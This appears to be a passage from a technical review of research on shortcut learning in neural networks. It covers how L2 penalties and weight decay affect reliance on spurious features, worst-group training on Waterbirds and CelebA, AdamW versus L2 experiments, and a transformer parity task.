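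Paren also combined one perfectly predictive feature with five shortcuts, each 60% predictive and two to six bits long. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers fitted the training data but usually missed the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was no longer possible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse.

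Paren attributes the differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs. They also had a lower learning rate, and they used weight decay and dropout, which the MLPs did not. Paren acknowledges these differences in setup.

The weight decay was probably too weak to explain the results. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.001, AdamW's decay removes only about 1% of each weight over 100,000 steps. Dropout is a more plausible influence, because it makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

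### Why an L2 penalty can favour a shortcut

A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so an L2 penalty can favour it over a more reliable feature with smaller values. Suppose a linear unit has two inputs and the labels are ±1. The reliable input always equals the label. The shortcut input is +4 or −4, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. Minimising half the mean squared error plus the L2 penalty gives the results below. The last column shows the output for a positive example on which the shortcut has the wrong sign.

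| λ | Contribution of the reliable input | Contribution of the shortcut | Output when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.68 | −0.49 |

Without a penalty, the unit ignores the shortcut. At λ = 1, it relies mainly on the shortcut and gets every exception wrong. If both inputs had the same strength, the reliable one would contribute more than the shortcut at every λ.

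A large network can also use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can get all of these wrong and lose little average accuracy. The researchers therefore measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate.

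They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with worst-group training, which minimises

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and the sum covers those examples. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

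| Dataset | L2 penalty | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard (λ = 0.0001) | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong (λ = 1) | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Standard (λ = 0.0001) | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong (λ = 0.1) | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training image. The loss was then close to zero for every group, so the two objectives had almost the same value. Worst-group training gave no improvement on CelebA and a moderate one on Waterbirds.

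A strong penalty prevented the networks from fitting all the training data. Ordinary training then lost accuracy on the rare groups, while worst-group training preserved it. The penalty also reduced the difference between training and test accuracy, so good results on the rare training images carried over to new ones. The same penalty therefore increased reliance on the shortcut under ordinary training and helped to reduce it under worst-group training. Average test accuracy stayed above 93% in all eight cases.

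A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, a language model, on a task where words such as "never" were the shortcut. Early stopping helped, and worst-group accuracy reached 77.7% with worst-group training, compared with 66.0% with ordinary training. Worst-group training also requires the designer to know the shortcut in advance, because every training example needs a group label.

### Changing only the weight decay

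More recent experiments vary the strength of weight decay while keeping the ordinary training objective. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained small ReLU networks to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from 1 and 2. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time in training but always indicated the wrong label in the test. With SGD, a stronger L2 penalty made the networks rely more on the shortcut.

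Under AdamW, the effect of weight decay also depended on how many inputs carried the shortcut, even at the same total strength. Without weight decay, accuracy on the test was about 96% whether the shortcut occupied 4 inputs or 196. With λ = 20, it fell to 75% for 4 inputs and 32% for 196. This decay is very strong, removing 2% of each weight per step at the learning rate used.

An L2 penalty limits the total size of the weights, whereas AdamW's decay acts more like a limit B on each weight separately. If k inputs carry a shortcut of total strength 1, each has a strength of 1/√k, so a hidden unit can respond to the shortcut with at most

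k · B · (1/√k) = B√k

This is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. Treny Ortega tested the explanation with plain SGD and an explicit limit on each weight. The table compares the methods at penalty strengths that give the same training loss.

| Method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with an L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with a limit on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

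SGD with an L2 penalty gives the same result in both columns because the two versions of the data differ only by a rotation, which does not affect this method. The explicit limit closely reproduces AdamW's results, which is good evidence for the explanation in this setting. AdamW's disadvantage on 196 inputs disappeared when the shortcut was twice as strong.

Weight decay could discourage a shortcut if the shortcut needed larger weights than the intended function. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, assume that shortcuts do need larger weights, and predict that moderate decay will eventually make a network abandon its shortcut. They tested the prediction on photographs with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy on photographs without borders was 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with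 strong decay. These figures do not support the idea that moderate decay helps. Strong decay also interfered with learning generally, so the shortcut may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

Weight decay can also make comparisons between methods for removing shortcuts misleading. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that use masks to show which parts of training images are misleading. For several of these methods, worst-group accuracy depended more on weight decay than on how many images had masks. An improvement credited to the masks may therefore be due to weight decay.

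In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained a transformer to determine whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd. A shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd, gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples. They tested the transformer only on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

With a weight decay of 0.1, 23 of 30 two-layer networks reached 100% on this test at some point during training. With a decay of 0.4, the number was 21, but 15 of those later fell almost to the shortcut's accuracy. Chou and Hoang conclude that networks can still learn the rule under stronger decay, but that the decay can make them lose it later. Their main measure misses these declines because it counts a run as a success if it is perfect at any single check.

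None of the 30 networks with a decay of 0.1 learned the rule when the shortcut was right only half the time and so gave no information. Chou and Hoang suggest that an informative shortcut helps because the network soon fits the examples that agree with it. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, so further learning comes from the exceptions. Single-layer networks showed the opposite pattern. Ten of 30 learned the rule when the shortcut was uninformative, and none did when it was 90% predictive.

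The uneven data may also help more directly. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the other four numbers have an even sum in 90% of the training examples. Daniely and Malach showed that an uneven input distribution can make a parity learnable by making individual inputs correlate with the label. Chou and Hoang's gradient measurements fit their explanation but do not rule this one out.
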